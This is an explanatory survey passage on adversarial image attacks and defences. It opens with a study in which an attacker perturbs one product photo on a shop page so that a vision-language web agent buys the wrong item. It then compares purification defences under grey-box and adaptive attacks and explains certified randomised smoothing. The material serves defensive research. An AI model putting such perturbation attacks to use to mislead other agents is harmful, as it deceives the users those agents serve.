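AI agents that read web pages are in this position, because an agent may run on an open model and anyone who supplies content for a page can prepare an attack on that model. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that uses the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent sees a picture of a shop page with five products and has to choose the one it was asked for. The attacker controls the photo of one wrong product and tries to make the agent choose that product instead.

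The perturbation budget is 64/255, large enough for people to see the change. Two annotators still identified the perturbed products at least as accurately as the clean ones, so the correct choice remained clear. The grey-box attacker knows the model and the task but not the defence. For each page, the attacker prepares eight perturbations, three of them optimised to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. A defence's score on a page is its result against the most damaging of the eight. Without a defence, the attacker got the agent to choose the wrong product on 43 of 60 pages.

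Lin and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. This adaptive attack ran 60 iterations through the defence, using exact gradients for the diffusion purifiers and BPDA for JPEG. They tested the resulting images with fresh random noise.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Grey-box accuracy | Adaptive accuracy | Attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 |
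| Added random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% | 60 |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 points | 45.0% | 30.0% | 20 |
| DiffCAP (diffusion) | 1.0 point | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 |

JPEG's 40.0% thus depended almost entirely on the attacker not knowing about the compression. Even a rough guess about the defence can help an attacker. In a separate test on photographs containing text, at ε = 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against perturbations prepared for qualities of 60 and above. Adding one perturbation prepared for a wider range of qualities reduced this to 57.1%.

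The better diffusion purifiers far outperformed JPEG in both tests. But their scores under adaptive attack are only upper limits, and with 60 pages the margin of error is roughly 10 to 13 points. On 20 pages, a longer attack lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the purifier with uniform noise and by 2.5 points for the four-step Divide-and-Conquer. On ten pages, raising the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 made almost no difference to accuracy, a sign that the attack was missing some of the worst perturbations.

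Two of these purifiers use side information from the input, and it added little or nothing. Divide-and-Conquer uses a mask to add more noise where the model's activations are strongest. Removing the mask lowered grey-box accuracy from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. SSNI estimates how much noise to add to each input, but its estimate barely changed when the photo had been attacked. On the full set of 60 pages, SSNI reached 56.7% grey-box accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy.

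How a purifier handles large images can matter as much as its design. Shrinking the whole input to 256 × 256 pixels, the size the diffusion model expects, lowered clean accuracy on the photographs containing text by 35.7 points, while processing overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points.

Repeated attempts are also hard to limit in this setting. Thousands of agents may open a dishonest seller's page, each with a fresh random draw, and the seller gains whenever any one of them makes the wrong choice.

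### How noise and voting give a guarantee

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system except the random noise it will draw. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, combined it with a purifier. To classify an image x, their system works as follows:

1. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
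2. A denoiser D cleans the noisy image.
3. An ordinary classifier f labels the result.
4. The system repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that a single run gives the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. A theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 shows that no change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

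can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and slightly more cautious version is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), provided that p_A is above one half.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, so R ≈ 0.64. The defender can only estimate p_A from a sample. If 9,000 of 10,000 runs agree, p_A is at least about 0.89 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius drops to about 0.61.

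The theorem works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy images around it, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Whatever the denoiser and classifier do, a change of length d can't reduce the winner's probability below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least Φ(0.28), or 61%, so the winner stays the same.

The guarantee comes from the noise and the vote, so it would hold even if D returned nonsense, although the winning label would then probably be wrong. A better denoiser makes the votes agree more often on the correct label, which increases the radius. Salman and colleagues state that their denoisers are meant to remove only the noise the system adds, not adversarial perturbations. The composition argument still applies to a single run, so an operator who skips the vote to save time loses the guarantee.

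DiffPure without guidance also starts by adding noise, so a vote over many of its runs could in principle be certified, but the radius would be small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its usual CIFAR-10 noise corresponds to σ ≈ 0.17. Even if 99% of the runs agree, this gives R ≈ 0.39, far less than the 1.74 that an attack with ε = 8/255 can reach.

### Why side information can break the guarantee

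The proof requires the input to affect the result only through the noisy image, so it doesn't cover a purifier that also receives guidance or a condition computed from the original input. CARSO adds randomness through codes at the decoder and computes its activations from the image without added noise, so the theorem does not apply to its eight reconstructions.

A defender can keep the guarantee by protecting the side information too. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let the noise level σ depend on the input. They prove that the certificate still holds as long as σ is constant throughout the certified region, and they formalize the proof in the proof checker Lean. To ensure that σ is constant, they choose it with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the main classifier's. *Adaptive Diffusion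 Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies a related idea to guided diffusion by also adding noise to the guidance.

### Certified accuracy since 2020

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Unlike accuracy under an attack, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from a small statistical risk of error.

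Salman and colleagues placed their denoiser in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. When they had no access to the classifier's weights, they trained the denoiser with substitute classifiers and still reached 31%. On CIFAR-10, training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's label worked better than training it to minimise pixel error, which agrees with Liao and colleagues' finding about feature matching.

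Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with an existing diffusion model and used a stronger classifier. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best by any method. They ran the diffusion model for only one step because classifiers were more accurate on its immediate estimate of the clean image than on the fully denoised result. They argue that each further step adds noise and can only destroy information about the original. Extra steps may make the image look better without improving the certificate, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* also found that they lowered clean accuracy.

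The one-step estimates still contain errors, which can mislead a classifier trained on clean images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) therefore searched for noise that made these errors as damaging as possible and trained the classifier on the resulting estimates. The table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet.

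| System | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 | R = 2.0 | R = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |

The 2025 figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues are the highest here, but they come from only 100 test images, so the 74% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 54.6% at radius 0.75 and 46.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 48.7% and 35.5% for the best 2022 version. The 2022 version scored higher at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, though it used a larger classifier.

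The first three rows also report the best result at each radius across several noise levels, whereas a defender has to choose one level in advance. With 10,000 samples, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ, so a system with σ = 0.5 has zero certified accuracy at radius 2.0. Sun and colleagues chose the noise for each input so that a single system would work at every radius. They succeeded in part, but in their own ImageNet comparison, their system did slightly worse than the ordinary one with σ = 0.5 at radii up to 1.5, so the method has no clear advantage on that dataset.

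### What the guarantee leaves out

The certified radii are small compared with the usual attacks. An L2 radius of 0.5 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture covers all L∞ attacks only up to a size of 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of one pixel step (1/255). Even a radius of 3.0 covers only about two steps, half the usual budget of 4/255. The attacks on web-page photos were far larger, with a possible L2 length of about 76. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for a rotated picture or a sticker on an object, because such changes usually move the pixels much further than the radius allows.

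Certification typically requires 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the compute for certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 100,000 samples each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per image with a fixed noise level and 23 seconds with their own method. Returning a label without calculating a radius takes perhaps 100 runs, which is still a lot for a busy service.

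*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the runs with a calculation that treats the network as roughly linear around the image, which cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten. The resulting certificates are only as reliable as that approximation, so they aren't directly comparable with certificates from an actual vote.

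Even an actual vote can produce a false certificate by chance. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that smoothing methods usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but argues that this is still too high for security-critical uses. At a rate of 0.1%, 50 of every 50,000 certified images would have false certificates. To reduce the risk, a defender must run the system more times on each image or accept a smaller radius.
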